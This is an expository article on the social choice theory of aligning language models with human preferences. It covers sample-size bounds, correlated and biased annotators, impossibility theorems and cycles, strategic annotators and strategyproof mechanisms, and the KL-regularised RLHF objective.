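Qiu uses Rademacher complexity instead of the VC dimension for scoring mechanisms, which handle rankings of three or more outcomes. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best-fitting candidate can match random noise in a sample. If the match is close, a high score in the sample is weak evidence of a high score in the population.

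With a finite number of issues, this leads to a simpler bound:

n ≥ (c/ε²) × [number of issues × N ln N + ln(1/δ)]

The first term in the brackets comes from counting the possible profiles. N outcomes can be ranked in N! ways (six for three outcomes), so I issues give (N!)^I profiles. The logarithm of that number is roughly I × N ln N. As with majority vote, the winner's average score is then within 2ε of the best available.

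The constant is again unspecified, but Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give figures for scores between 0 and 1. At ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, with three outcomes per issue, three issues require 1,813 pairs, twenty require 7,905 and 1,000 require about 359,000. For large numbers of issues, this is roughly 360 answers per issue, as if the developer ran a separate poll on each.

The required sample is so large because the bound assumes that answers on one issue reveal nothing about the best ranking on another. Qiu notes that the general version, based on Rademacher complexity, could give a smaller sample size if the developer knew how the issues were related. The medical cut-off is an extreme case, since every answer depends on the same number. A chatbot is probably somewhere in between, because people's answers about one medical prompt help predict their answers about similar prompts,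 but not about jokes.

### Several answers from the same person

All these figures assume that each answer comes from a new random draw of a person and an issue, but annotators usually answer many questions. Someone who likes cautious replies will probably keep choosing them, so their hundredth answer is less informative than a new person's first.

If each person gives m answers and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then

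effective sample size = total answers / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here, ρ is the correlation between one person's answers in whether they agree with the profile that the developer is judging. Every answer counts in full when ρ = 0, and a person's later answers add nothing when ρ = 1. The divisor is the factor by which this correlation increases the variance of the average. Each answer is correlated with the m − 1 others from the same person, and each of those adds ρ to the divisor.

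Even a small correlation greatly reduces the effective sample size when m is large. At ρ = 0.05, 30,000 answers from 40 people are equivalent to about 780 independent answers, which is barely enough to judge a single fixed profile. The same number of answers from 3,000 people is equivalent to about 20,700. Asking the 40 people for more answers would add almost nothing, because at this correlation each person's answers can never be equivalent to more than 1/0.05 = 20 independent ones, which limits 40 people to 800.

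The next table applies the formula to three public datasets, assuming that ρ is 0.05 and that everyone in a dataset gave the same number of answers.

| Dataset | Answers | People | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2022 | 169,352 | 115 | 2,270 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 14,600 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 55,700 |

On these assumptions, PRISM is equivalent to more than six times as many independent answers as Anthropic's dataset, although it contains less than a sixth as many answers. The true figures are probably lower for all three datasets, because some annotators contributed much more than others. Hoeffding's inequality also requires independent answers, and the formula only roughly compensates for the lack of independence. It corrects the variance of the average but doesn't provide a strict guarantee.

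The correlation ρ can vary widely even between populations with identical percentages for every request, like the two in the three-request example. In the first, some people agree with ABB on everything and others on nothing, so a person's answer to one request is a good predictor of their answer to the next, and ρ is about 0.78. In the second, everyone agrees with ABB on at least half of the total weight, and ρ is only about 0.08. If 100 people each answer ten randomly drawn requests, their 1,000 answers give as much information as about 125 independent answers in the first population and 590 in the second. Repeated answers therefore add the least information when a profile pleases some people completely and others not at all. A developer can estimate ρ from its own data if it records who gave which answers.

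If ten people judge each of 300 prompts, the 3,000 answers cover only 300 issues. Having ten answers per prompt shows how opinion divides on each issue, but one answer to each of 3,000 different prompts would usually be better for estimating population utility.

### Shared conditions and shared bias

Answers from different people can also be correlated. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers annotators who work for the same company, in the same region, on similar material. It uses the same formula, with a group of co-workers in place of one person and one answer from each worker. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their answers carry only about as much information as 48 independent ones.

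That figure is hypothetical. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that their correlation values are only illustrative and that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators. Surveys of other clustered groups have found substantial correlations, including on attitudes and sensitive subjects, but a contractor's staff might differ from one another as much as people in any other group. The uncertainty matters because at a correlation of 0.01, the same 1,000 annotators would be worth about 334 independent answers.

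A developer can make up for the precision lost to correlation by recruiting more groups, but this doesn't remove a bias that affects all the groups. For example, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that the strain of reading about violence or self-harm for hours might lead annotators to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and validation. Suppose 20% of answers come from annotators under this strain, and it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply. Overall support for that reply then rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points, whether the developer collects 100 answers or a million.

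When the answers are biased, collecting more of them can make the developer more likely to pick the reply that most people don't want. If 49% of the public wants the comforting reply, a bias of 3 points raises its recorded support to 52%. The comforting reply then wins about two thirds of the time with 100 answers, 90% of the time with 1,000 and almost always with 10,000.

The evidence for this particular bias is indirect and comes mostly from content moderation, where researchers and journalists have documented psychological strain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the effect of this strain on preference data as a hypothesis to test. They suggest checking whether annotators' choices drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts. The same arithmetic applies to more ordinary causes of bias, such as an instruction that everyone misreads or a widespread habit of choosing longer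 replies. The error of 0.05 in the bounds covers only chance variation in the sample, so any shared bias adds to it.

### Small groups

A sample can be large enough for the population as a whole and still contain very little about a small group. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a random sample of 1,000 answers includes about 20 from its members, usually between 11 and 29. In the three-request example, those 20 would be about ten answers on medicine, six on politics and four on the joke. Even if all 20 were about the same question, the margin of error for the group's opinion would be about 22 percentage points.

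The group also has little influence on the result. Giving its members nothing instead of everything they want lowers population utility by 0.02, which is less than the error of 0.05 that the developer accepted. The guarantee for the chosen profile is looser still, because it allows a loss of 2ε, or 0.10. A profile that served 90% of people as well as the best candidate and gave the other 10% nothing would still satisfy the guarantee.

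To get 738 answers from the 2% by random sampling, the developer would have to collect about 36,900 answers in total. Recruiting 738 members of the group separately, then weighting their answers down to 2% when combining them with everyone else's, is much cheaper. Either way, the developer learns what the group wants, but majority vote still gives the group only 2% of the influence, so protecting it requires a different rule.

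### The cost of representing several groups

Some rules choose several winners so that different groups each get something. A developer might use one to offer a few versions of a model, or to adopt a short list of principles for a model to follow. Kehne asks how many sampled ballots such a rule needs to choose a committee of k winners from m candidates. Each ballot lists every candidate one voter approves of, so it contains far more information than an individual-issue pair.

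The basic requirement is justified representation. For a committee of k seats, if at least 1/k of the population approves of the same candidate, at least one of those people must approve of someone on the committee. With ten seats, this applies to any group of at least 10% that agrees on a candidate.

Kehne presents a rule that meets a stronger version of this requirement with on the order of k⁴ ln(m/δ) ballots, ignoring powers of ln k. The fourth power comes from the accuracy required. A suitable committee can always cover groups larger than 1/(k + 1), and the requirement applies only to groups of at least 1/k, so the rule can tolerate errors of roughly the difference, 1/k². With ten seats, it has to distinguish 10% from 9.1%. Since the sample size grows as 1/ε², an error of 1/k² gives the factor of k⁴.

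A simpler approach treats every possible committee as a separate candidate and applies the union bound. There are up to m^k committees, and the logarithm of that number adds another factor of k, giving a total of order k⁵ ln m. Kehne avoids this extra factor by first choosing a roughly good committee from a smaller sample, then swapping members in smaller and smaller groups, which leaves fewer alternatives to compare at each step. This may not reduce the sample at realistic sizes, though, because the k⁴ figure leaves out powers of ln k, including a ninth power that is about 1,800 for ten seats.

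Kehne proves that some elections require at least on the order of k³ ballots if the acceptable failure probability shrinks as k grows. The worst-case sample is between the order of k³ and k⁴, so doubling the number of seats multiplies it by roughly 8 to 16.

A sample cannot guarantee a slightly stricter requirement, which protects every group larger than 1/(k + 1) of the population instead of 1/k. Suppose 26 people elect a committee of four (k = 4) from five candidates. One candidate has six supporters, the other four have five each, and nobody approves of more than one candidate. Only the group of six is larger than a fifth of the population, so its candidate must get a seat. But if 25 ballots are sampled and the missing one is from the group of six, all five candidates have five supporters in the sample, so there is no way to tell which one must get a seat. In larger populations, the groups'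 sizes can differ by an arbitrarily small fraction of the population, so no fixed number of ballots is always enough.

Kehne also tested several rules on five participatory budgeting votes from Warsaw and Amsterdam, in which residents had approved local projects. He drew 500 samples at each size, from 10 to 250 ballots, and ignored the projects' costs. The rules designed for proportionality found suitable committees with far fewer ballots than the theory suggests. The worst cases arise when the population divides into k separate groups of almost equal size, each with its own candidate, but real opinions rarely divide so neatly. If the requirement is relaxed to protect only groups that are somewhat larger, about k² ballots are enough even in the worst case.

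### The cost of common ground

A developer may instead want a single text that nobody has strong reason to reject, such as one principle for how a model should discuss abortion. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) study this problem when a language model can write an unlimited number of statements. They give each group a veto in proportion to its size. A group of 30% can block a statement if all its members prefer the same set of alternatives to it and that set makes up more than 70% of what the language model would write. Allowing an error of ε raises this threshold to 70% plus ε.

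In Chooi and colleagues' method, a language model writes a batch of statements, and randomly chosen people take turns striking out the one they like least until only one is left. The number of statements and the number of turns both grow roughly as 1/ε², regardless of the population's size. Chooi and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

The sample doesn't have to grow with the population, even though a large population contains an enormous number of groups. For each statement in the batch that ought to lose, the proof uses only one group that could block it and one set of alternatives that the group prefers. Hoeffding's inequality shows that the sample probably represents both in about the right proportions. The union bound then has to cover only the statements in the batch.

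Chooi and colleagues specify their constant, which Qiu does not. At ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 48,000 statements and the same number of turns, and the first person would have to find the worst of all those statements. People could instead compare two statements at a time, but the whole process would then take more than a billion comparisons.

Much smaller samples did well in an experiment in which, for each of six political topics, GPT-5-mini wrote 100 statements and played 100 voters with different backgrounds. A rule based on the same vetoes was given only 20 of the statements and 20 of the voters, yet its choices survived every veto at an error that averaged at most 0.0014. The test was easy on five of the topics, where a statement picked at random averaged only about 0.01. The rule made more difference on abortion, where a random choice averaged 0.061. However,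 the voters were simulated, and the rule sampled a fifth of them, a larger share than any developer could sample from the public.

In *Probably Approximately Consensus*, Blair, Armstrong and colleagues (2026) simplify the problem by assuming more about opinions. They place all positions on a line, for example from rapid AI development to a permanent ban on some capabilities, and assume that each person approves of one unbroken stretch of it. They look for the stretch with the highest total net approval, giving more weight to positions that come up more often. There are infinitely many stretches, but their VC dimension is only 2 because no stretch can include two positions and leave out one between them.

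Blair and colleagues also give explicit constants. Their bound requires about 274,000 sampled positions, each judged by every voter, to estimate every stretch's net approval to within 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 95% confidence. In simulations with 100 voters, far fewer positions were usually enough. Leaving out voters was more harmful, and the results got worse quickly as the share consulted fell. Blair and colleagues suspect this was because there were only 100 voters and their opinions were unrelated, so those consulted revealed little about the rest.

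They had more success when they chose each question based on the voter's earlier answers. The procedure first looks for one position that the voter approves of, then finds each end of the approved stretch by repeatedly asking about the midpoint of the remaining range. With 100,000 sampled positions, this took slightly more than 30 questions per voter instead of 100,000. It assumes that each voter approves of a single unbroken stretch. If someone would accept either a full medical answer or a plain referral but dislikes everything in between, the search could find one of the acceptable answers and miss the other.

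## What no rule can guarantee

With a large enough sample, a mechanism can come close to the best available average agreement. But no mechanism can guarantee certain other properties, even if the developer collects complete answers from everyone alive. The best-known result of this kind is the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which applies whenever people rank three or more alternatives.

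### Arrow's theorem

Take a rule that turns every voter's complete ranking into one ranking for the group. Arrow wanted it to have three properties:

- **Pareto efficiency:** if everyone prefers one alternative to another, the group's ranking puts it higher.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's order of two alternatives depends only on how each voter orders those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no voter whose preferences always become the group's.

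He proved that with three or more alternatives, no rule has all three properties for every possible set of rankings. A rule that breaks one of the properties for some rankings may still behave well on nearly every set that occurs in practice, so the theorem doesn't show that rules fail often.

### The axioms for a sample

Arrow's rules use complete ballots, so the same voters always get the same result, but a representational mechanism's output depends on which people and issues are sampled. Qiu's paper therefore requires each property to hold with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as the sample grows. For example, if 1,000 answers leave a 1% chance of failure, 2,000 leave about 0.01%.

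Qiu's version of Pareto efficiency compares two candidate profiles that are identical except that two outcomes of one issue have swapped places. If everyone prefers the order in one profile, the mechanism must not choose the other. Because both profiles must be candidates, the axiom never requires a profile that training can't produce, but it also doesn't cover many unanimous preferences. In the three-request example, ABB and BBB differ only on the medical question, so the axiom covers a unanimous preference there. No two candidates differ only on the joke, so even if everyone wanted the joke, a mechanism could choose a profile in which the AI refuses to tell it and still satisfy the axiom.

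Under independence, if the same share of people in two populations prefers one outcome to another, the mechanism must rank those two outcomes in the same order for both.

Convergence is a new requirement. Unless the population is split exactly evenly between two outcomes, the mechanism must settle on one order for them as the sample grows. This rules out mechanisms that continue to order the two at random even when a majority prefers one.

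Non-dictatorship then holds automatically. Individual-issue pairs are anonymous, so a mechanism can't distinguish between groups of the same size. If one group making up 40% of the population could impose either order of two outcomes on everyone else, any other group of that size could too, and the two groups might want opposite orders. This argument rules out dictatorship by any group smaller than half the population, whereas Arrow's condition rules it out only for individuals. The argument assumes that each answer comes from a new, randomly chosen person. That assumption can fail in real datasets, where an annotator who supplies a tenth of the comparisons has far more influence than one who supplies a single comparison.

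By Qiu's weak impossibility theorem, no representational mechanism satisfies Pareto efficiency, independence and convergence for every population when issues have three or more outcomes and every profile is a candidate. Qiu proves this by dividing the population into an odd number of equal groups. The members of each group agree with each other, so each group acts as a single voter in Arrow's theorem. An odd number of groups can't tie on any pair of outcomes, so convergence ensures that the mechanism produces a definite ranking, and Arrow's theorem applies.

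The theorem does not apply to issues with only two outcomes, because there is no third alternative that could affect the choice between them. Training from human feedback still faces a similar difficulty, even though annotators usually compare two responses at a time, because the candidate space is restricted. Three responses to the same prompt give three comparisons, which have eight possible combinations of answers. Two of these are circular (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse), and a reward model's scores can reproduce only the other six.

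### A population that defeats every mechanism

Qiu's second theorem has a direct proof, which also shows the source of the problem. We write u for the full medical answer, v for the brief answer and w for the referral. We assume that training can produce every ranking of them and that some mechanism satisfies all the axioms.

Suppose two thirds of people prefer u to v and the other third prefer v to u. By convergence, the mechanism settles on an order. If that order puts u above v, the two thirds have prevailed on that pair against everyone else.

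The two thirds then control other pairs too. Suppose they all prefer u to w, while the remaining third has any mixture of views about u and w. By independence, people's opinions of v can't affect the order of u and w, so we can choose those opinions freely. Let the two thirds rank u above v and v above w, and let everyone else put v above both u and w. The mechanism puts u above v, because the two thirds prevail on that pair, and v above w, because everybody agrees. It must therefore put u above w, whatever the others think of those two replies. The same argument with the letters exchanged shows that the two thirds control every pair, in either order. Qiu calls this step the field expansion lemma, and it works for a group of any size that prevails on one pair against unanimous opposition.

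Now divide the two thirds into groups of 2/9 and 4/9 and give everyone a full ranking.

| Share of people | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/9 | u | v | w |
| 4/9 | w | u | v |
| 3/9 | v | w | u |

The 2/9 and the 4/9 all prefer u to v, so the mechanism puts u above v. If it puts w below u, only the 2/9 agree, because everyone else prefers w to u. If it puts w above u, then w is also above v, and only the 4/9 prefer w to v. Either way, a group smaller than half has prevailed over everyone else. By the lemma, that group controls every pair, which contradicts non-dictatorship. If the mechanism had instead put v above u, the one third would already have been such a group. So no mechanism satisfies all the axioms.

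This population's majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle: 6/9 prefer u to v, 5/9 prefer v to w, and 7/9 prefer w to u.

### How common are cycles?

Mishra (2023) made an early attempt to apply these ideas to language models in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*. In his example, 30% of annotators rank three responses 1, 2, 3, another 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and the remaining 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. This means 55% prefer 1 to 2, 75% prefer 2 to 3, and 70% prefer 3 to 1, which is a cycle, although he doesn't point it out. Mishra concluded from Arrow's theorem that developers should publish their voting rules, which is sensible, since different rules can pick different winners from the same rankings.

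Mishra also used the economist Amartya Sen's theorem that no rule can always respect unanimous preferences while letting at least two people each decide a matter private to them. Mishra's example has two annotators and three statements about a political party, saying that it is fascist, that it is not fascist, and that the matter is complicated. The first annotator ranks them, from best to worst, complicated, fascist, not fascist, and may decide between "complicated" and "fascist". The second may decide between "not fascist" and "complicated". Mishra has the second annotator rank them not fascist, complicated, fascist, which creates no conflict because the two decisions reproduce that ranking. A conflict appears if the second annotator instead ranks them fascist, not fascist, complicated. The private decisions then put "not fascist" above "complicated" and "complicated" above "fascist", although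 both annotators prefer "fascist" to "not fascist". Mishra concluded from the theorem that developers should build models for narrower groups of users. This helps only if the members of each group agree more, because the theorem applies to any group of two or more people.

None of this shows how likely cycles are. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no ties, a reward model can agree with every majority if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) give an example in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. If two thirds of people prefer response A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, a Bradley–Terry model would have to score the preferred response in each pair higher by ln 2, or about 0.69. Those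 three differences add up to about 2.08, but score differences around a cycle always add up to zero.

Liu and colleagues found in a simulation that, with three responses, about 6% of all possible mixes of rankings contain a cycle. The simulation weighted every mix equally, including many that no real public would produce. They also prove that, with at least three annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. One reason is that a cycle needs only three responses, and the number of possible trios grows quickly, from 120 with 10 responses to 161,700 with 100.

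The theorem requires the number of responses to grow. Dong and colleagues describe the probability of a cycle as rising with the number of annotators, but the theorem doesn't show that, and adding annotators can lower it. Liu and colleagues' main model gives every response a weight. Each annotator builds a ranking from the top by repeatedly drawing one of the remaining responses, with chances in proportion to the weights. If one response has twice the weight of another, each annotator prefers it with probability 2/3. A majority of three annotators then prefers it 74% of the time, and a majority of 101 does so more than 99.9% of the time. When the list of responses is fixed and their weights all differ, adding annotators brings the majority preferences into line with the order of the weights, which cannot contain a cycle. Many of the cycles in this model therefore occur by chance because the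 panel is small. Only responses with equal weights keep producing cycles however many annotators there are.

A best response can still exist when other responses form a cycle. In another example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. The chance that such a winner exists also approaches zero as responses are added, though much more slowly. With three annotators, it roughly halves each time the number of responses quadruples.

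Cycles also need a particular kind of disagreement. If nobody ranks the brief medical answer last, for example, the three responses cannot form a cycle. Anyone who prefers the full answer to the brief one must rank the three full, brief, referral, and if those people are a majority, their ranking decides every comparison. The same is true of people who prefer the referral to the brief answer. If neither group is a majority, the brief answer beats both of the others. Cycles are probably rare when a prompt has a few responses and one is an obvious compromise. They are more likely when a developer compares many responses that people like about equally, but the choice of winner also matters less in that case.

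### Giving up independence

Majority voting resolves a cycle by giving up independence. If we treat the three comparisons in Qiu's population as two-outcome issues of equal weight, and take the six consistent rankings as the candidates, the majority vote mechanism picks the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise judgements.

| Ranking | Share of pairwise judgements it agrees with |
| --- | --- |
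| w, u, v | 17/27 |
| v, w, u | 15/27 |
| w, v, u | 14/27 |
| u, v, w | 13/27 |
| u, w, v | 12/27 |
| v, u, w | 10/27 |

The winning ranking is w, u, v, with 17/27 (63%) agreement. No ranking can follow all three majorities, which would give 18/27, so the mechanism overrules the narrowest one, the 5/9 of annotators who prefer the brief answer (v) to the referral (w).

Suppose the 3/9 who rank v, w, u come to like the full answer best and switch to u, v, w. Nobody has changed how they rank the brief answer against the referral. Yet the best ranking is now u, v, w, with 19/27, and the brief answer has moved above the referral. The same reversal would happen if the developer left out the full answer, because the brief answer would then beat the referral by 5/9 to 4/9. A developer can therefore influence how some responses are ranked by choosing which others to show.

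This limitation seems tolerable. When there is no cycle, the mechanism follows every majority, so a third response can't change the order of two others unless it creates a cycle. Under the Borda count, which standard reward modelling approximates, a third response can change the order even when there is no cycle. In Qiu's population, the Borda count puts the referral first and ties the other two responses, while Copeland's rule ties all three.

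The main practical obstacle is the number of rankings to compare, since ten responses can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways. A developer that trains a reward model on annotators' comparisons avoids this obstacle because it doesn't search through those rankings.

### Restricting the candidate space

The impossibility can also disappear if training can produce only some rankings. Suppose training can only move a model along a scale from full answers to referrals, with brief answers always in the middle. The only possible rankings are then full, then brief, then referral, and the reverse. A majority vote between the full answer and the referral chooses between these two rankings, so no cycle can affect the result.

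Qiu uses the idea of a privileged ordering to find out which restrictions help. An ordering of some outcomes is privileged if you can take any candidate profile that orders them differently, rearrange only those outcomes to match, and always get another profile in the candidate space. In the jury example, community service above prison is privileged for the defendant charged with the smaller burglary, because making the jury's recommendation for that defendant more lenient never breaks the rule against punishing the smaller burglary more harshly, whereas making it harsher might.

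An arrow runs from one outcome to another whenever putting the first above the second is privileged. An issue is cyclically privileged if the arrows form a loop through at least three different outcomes. Qiu proves that if arrows run from u to v and from v to w, one also runs from u to w. Arrows therefore run in both directions between any two outcomes on such a loop, so training can rearrange these outcomes freely, and the proof about u, v and w applies to any three of them.

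The strong impossibility theorem shows that if even one issue is cyclically privileged, no mechanism can satisfy Pareto efficiency and the strong versions of independence and convergence together for every population. The strong versions apply only to pairs of outcomes with arrows in both directions, because for other pairs the candidate space may prevent a mechanism from satisfying them.

Strong independence is also more demanding in one respect, since it forbids people's answers on other issues from affecting the order of such a pair. This is a strange requirement for a language model, because developers want answers about one medical prompt to inform the model's replies to similar prompts. Violating the axiom for this reason is not obviously a flaw in a mechanism.

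In the example with the scale, the full answer and the referral have arrows to each other, but the brief answer has none, so there is no loop of three. The majority vote between the two ends satisfies all the axioms. But if everybody likes the brief answer best, the mechanism still ranks it second, because the restriction removes the conflict by ruling out any ranking that puts the brief answer first. The mechanism still satisfies Pareto efficiency, because no two candidates differ only in where they place the brief answer relative to one other reply.

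Qiu also proves a partial converse. For any pattern of arrows without a loop of three or more, there is a candidate space that has at least those arrows and a mechanism that satisfies all the axioms. The construction divides the outcomes into singles and pairs, fixes the order of these blocks in advance, and uses majority votes only to order the outcomes within each pair. With six outcomes in three pairs, it allows only eight of the 720 possible rankings.

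Different candidate spaces can have the same arrows, though, and the construction provides only one space for each pattern of arrows. It is not known whether every candidate space without a loop allows a suitable mechanism, so a developer that found no loops could not yet conclude that it had escaped the problem. Finding the arrows would also be hard, because a model's tendencies are matters of degree, as Qiu acknowledges, and rarely make a ranking strictly impossible.

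### Randomising

Another option is to let the model vary its replies. Nash learning looks for a policy that no other policy can beat. Liu and colleagues prove that, if no majorities tie, this policy puts all its probability on the Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other, when there is one, and otherwise spreads it over at least three responses.

In Qiu's population, the policy gives each reply with a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. It gives the brief answer 5/9 of the time, the referral 3/9 and the full answer 1/9. Against any single reply, it wins exactly half the time. Oddly, the brief answer appears most often, although majority voting ranked it last.

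This mixing, which Liu and colleagues present as a way to preserve minority preferences, does so only when no response beats every other. A response that beats every rival by 51 to 49 gets all the probability, even though 49% preferred the rival in each comparison. Even when the policy mixes responses, the proportions need not match what people want. In Qiu's population, 4/9 like the referral best, 3/9 the brief answer and 2/9 the full answer. The population-proportional rule of Kim and colleagues would give the replies those shares here, because each reply's worst head-to-head result happens to equal its share.

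Mixing avoids the impossibility theorem because it does not converge to a single ranking. Like the proportional rule, it can give the same user different answers to the same question.

### Answering strategically

In the examples so far, annotators have answered honestly. In the ten-answer sample from the three-request example, AAA won with six agreements because both people who judged the joke wanted it. Suppose one of them actually holds the profile ABA, which means they want a full medical answer, political neutrality and the joke.

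| Their answer on the joke | AAA | BBB | ABB | Chosen profile | Their agreement with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (honest) | 6 | 4 | 5 | AAA | 0.7 |
| B (dishonest) | 5 | 5 | 6 | ABB | 0.8 |

By pretending not to want the joke, this annotator loses it but gains political neutrality, which matters more to them. The lie works because the mechanism uses votes on whole profiles, so an answer about jokes also affects the outcome on politics.

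The public also benefits in this case, since population utility rises from 0.51 to 0.59, but it can just as easily lose. Suppose the sample splits about as the population does, so that ABB wins with six agreements to five each for AAA and BBB. The person who rejected the joke holds AAB and would like the model to take political sides. If they claim to want the joke, AAA wins with six, their agreement rises from 0.7 to 0.8, and population utility falls from 0.59 to 0.51.

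Both liars need to know roughly how other people answered and which profiles training can produce. Paid annotators usually know neither, and one answer among 100,000 rarely changes the result. An organised group with a shared cause is a more realistic worry, particularly if a developer invites the public to take part.

### Voting query by query

A mechanism is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes such mechanisms as menus. Everyone else's answers determine a list of behaviours that one participant can bring about, and a strategyproof mechanism always delivers that participant's favourite from the list. The annotator who holds ABA faced a menu of AAA and ABB and preferred ABB, but answering honestly produced AAA.

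Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that voting separately on each query removes the incentive to vote dishonestly. Participants each vote for one of two replies to each query. An extra vote for a reply must never make that reply less likely to be chosen, and a reply that gets every vote must be chosen. A dishonest vote can then only help the reply the participant likes less, and it does not affect any other query.

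This family includes a separate majority vote on each query and random dictatorship, in which the model answers each query as a randomly chosen participant would. In the three-request example, the majority votes give ABA, with a population utility of 0.63. Random dictatorship gives reply A 60% of the time on medicine, 30% on politics and 60% on the joke, for a population utility of about 0.54.

Training might not be able to produce ABA. Wojtowicz and colleagues address this by assuming that each person's utility is linear in the same features the model uses to choose replies. They prove that a single model can then give every person the same average utility as the separate decisions would, or arbitrarily close to it, although it may answer particular queries differently. The three-request example breaks that assumption, because people distinguish crude jokes from political opinions while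 the trainable model can't treat them separately. If the developer has to replace ABA with the nearest available profile, the proof no longer covers the result. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are only approximate when the features leave out something people care about.

Separate votes also ignore how much people care. In the worst case, random dictatorship achieves almost none of the available welfare. This happens when a few people care intensely and nearly everyone else slightly prefers the opposite, as with the chatbot that leaves out grants for low-income students.

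The researchers tested how much this matters using data on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies. The chatbot data came from 2,387 annotators in Community Alignment. Random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best achievable welfare on all four datasets, because the extreme pattern did not occur. On the chatbot data, it still left some people worse off than they would be with a model that picks replies at random, but so did standard training and the policy with the highest total welfare. The experiment measures how much welfare the rule loses when the fitted preferences are accurate. It doesn't show whether the rule would lead annotators to answer more honestly.

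### What honesty costs

A developer that wants strong preferences to count for more has to estimate their strength, which gives annotators a reason to exaggerate. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two annotators and two features, which could be thoroughness and warmth. The first annotator values only thoroughness and the second only warmth. One reply scores 0.5 on both features, and the other scores 0.75 on thoroughness and zero on warmth. If both annotators answer honestly, the balanced reply wins, because its total value is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the other's is 0.75. But the first annotator can pretend to dislike warmth as much as they like thoroughness. This cancels out the second annotator's preference, so the thorough reply wins. The first annotator's utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's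 falls from 0.5 to zero.

The method in this example maximises total welfare, and Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single dishonest annotator can make it almost arbitrarily bad. They show that MaxMin-RLHF, which protects the worst-off group, can also be manipulated.

If a method is strategyproof, meaning that no annotator can gain by misreporting their preferences, it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case with k annotators, or 1% with 100, however many answers it collects. The proof turns the training problem into an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. By this theorem, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two alternatives. That voter may disagree with everyone else, and the two alternatives may be ones that nobody likes. But the limit is for the worst case over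 all possible preferences, and if annotators largely agree, following one of them does little harm.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that standard training on pooled comparisons approaches a strategyproof mechanism when annotators always pick the reply they prefer and the training queries match those the model will face. This seems to contradict the claim that existing methods reward lying, but the results differ because of how the model uses the answers. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' analysis, the model gives each reply with roughly the probability that annotators chose it, so an answer about one query affects only that query. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider methods that estimate people's tastes and then search for the policy with the best overall score, so a small exaggeration can change the model's behaviour completely. Developers who train a policy hard towards high scores are closer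 to the second case.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose replacing the average with a median. Their method estimates each annotator's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature, and chooses a cautious policy that allows for errors in the estimates. Suppose three annotators value caution at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. If the third claims a value of 5 instead, the average rises from 0.5 to 1.87, but the median stays at 0.4.

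The remaining incentive to lie shrinks as each annotator answers more questions, and the policy approaches the best one as the number of annotators and the number of answers from each both increase. These results also require a candidate space in which training can adjust every feature independently, which again excludes a model whose jokes and political opinions can't be changed separately. The median must also be close to the average, which fails when a few people care far more than the rest.

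The method needs many answers from each annotator. One term in the upper bound on lost welfare grows as k√(d/n), where k is the number of annotators, d is the number of features and n is the number of answers per annotator. With 100 annotators and 15 features, reducing that term to 0.1 would take 15 million answers from each annotator if the unstated constants were 1. The true requirement may be much lower, since the bound is only an upper limit. But the method is clearly better suited to long sessions with each annotator, which makes it harder to spread the questions over many people.

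## Turning the combined preferences into trained behaviour

After combining people's answers, a developer still has to train a model to act on the result. The developer can convert the answers into scores and train the model to earn high ones, or ask people to choose written principles and train the model to follow them. Both methods can change the balance between majority and minority views, so the trained model may behave quite differently from what the sample's answers suggest.

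### From scores to a policy

In standard training from human feedback, the policy earns the reward model's score for each response and pays a penalty for moving away from its starting point, the reference model. For a single prompt, training maximises

average score − β × (distance from the reference)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(policy probability / reference probability) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models behave identically and positive otherwise.

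The best policy has a simple formula, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, take as their starting point:

policy probability = reference probability × e^(score/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check the formula, call the policy it describes the target and solve for the score, which gives

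score = β × ln(target probability / reference probability) + β × ln Z

If we put this into the quantity that training maximises, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

β × ln Z − β × (distance from the target)

The policy can't affect ln Z, so the best it can do is reduce the distance to zero by matching the target.

With two replies, Z cancels as well:

odds of A = reference odds of A × e^(lead/β)

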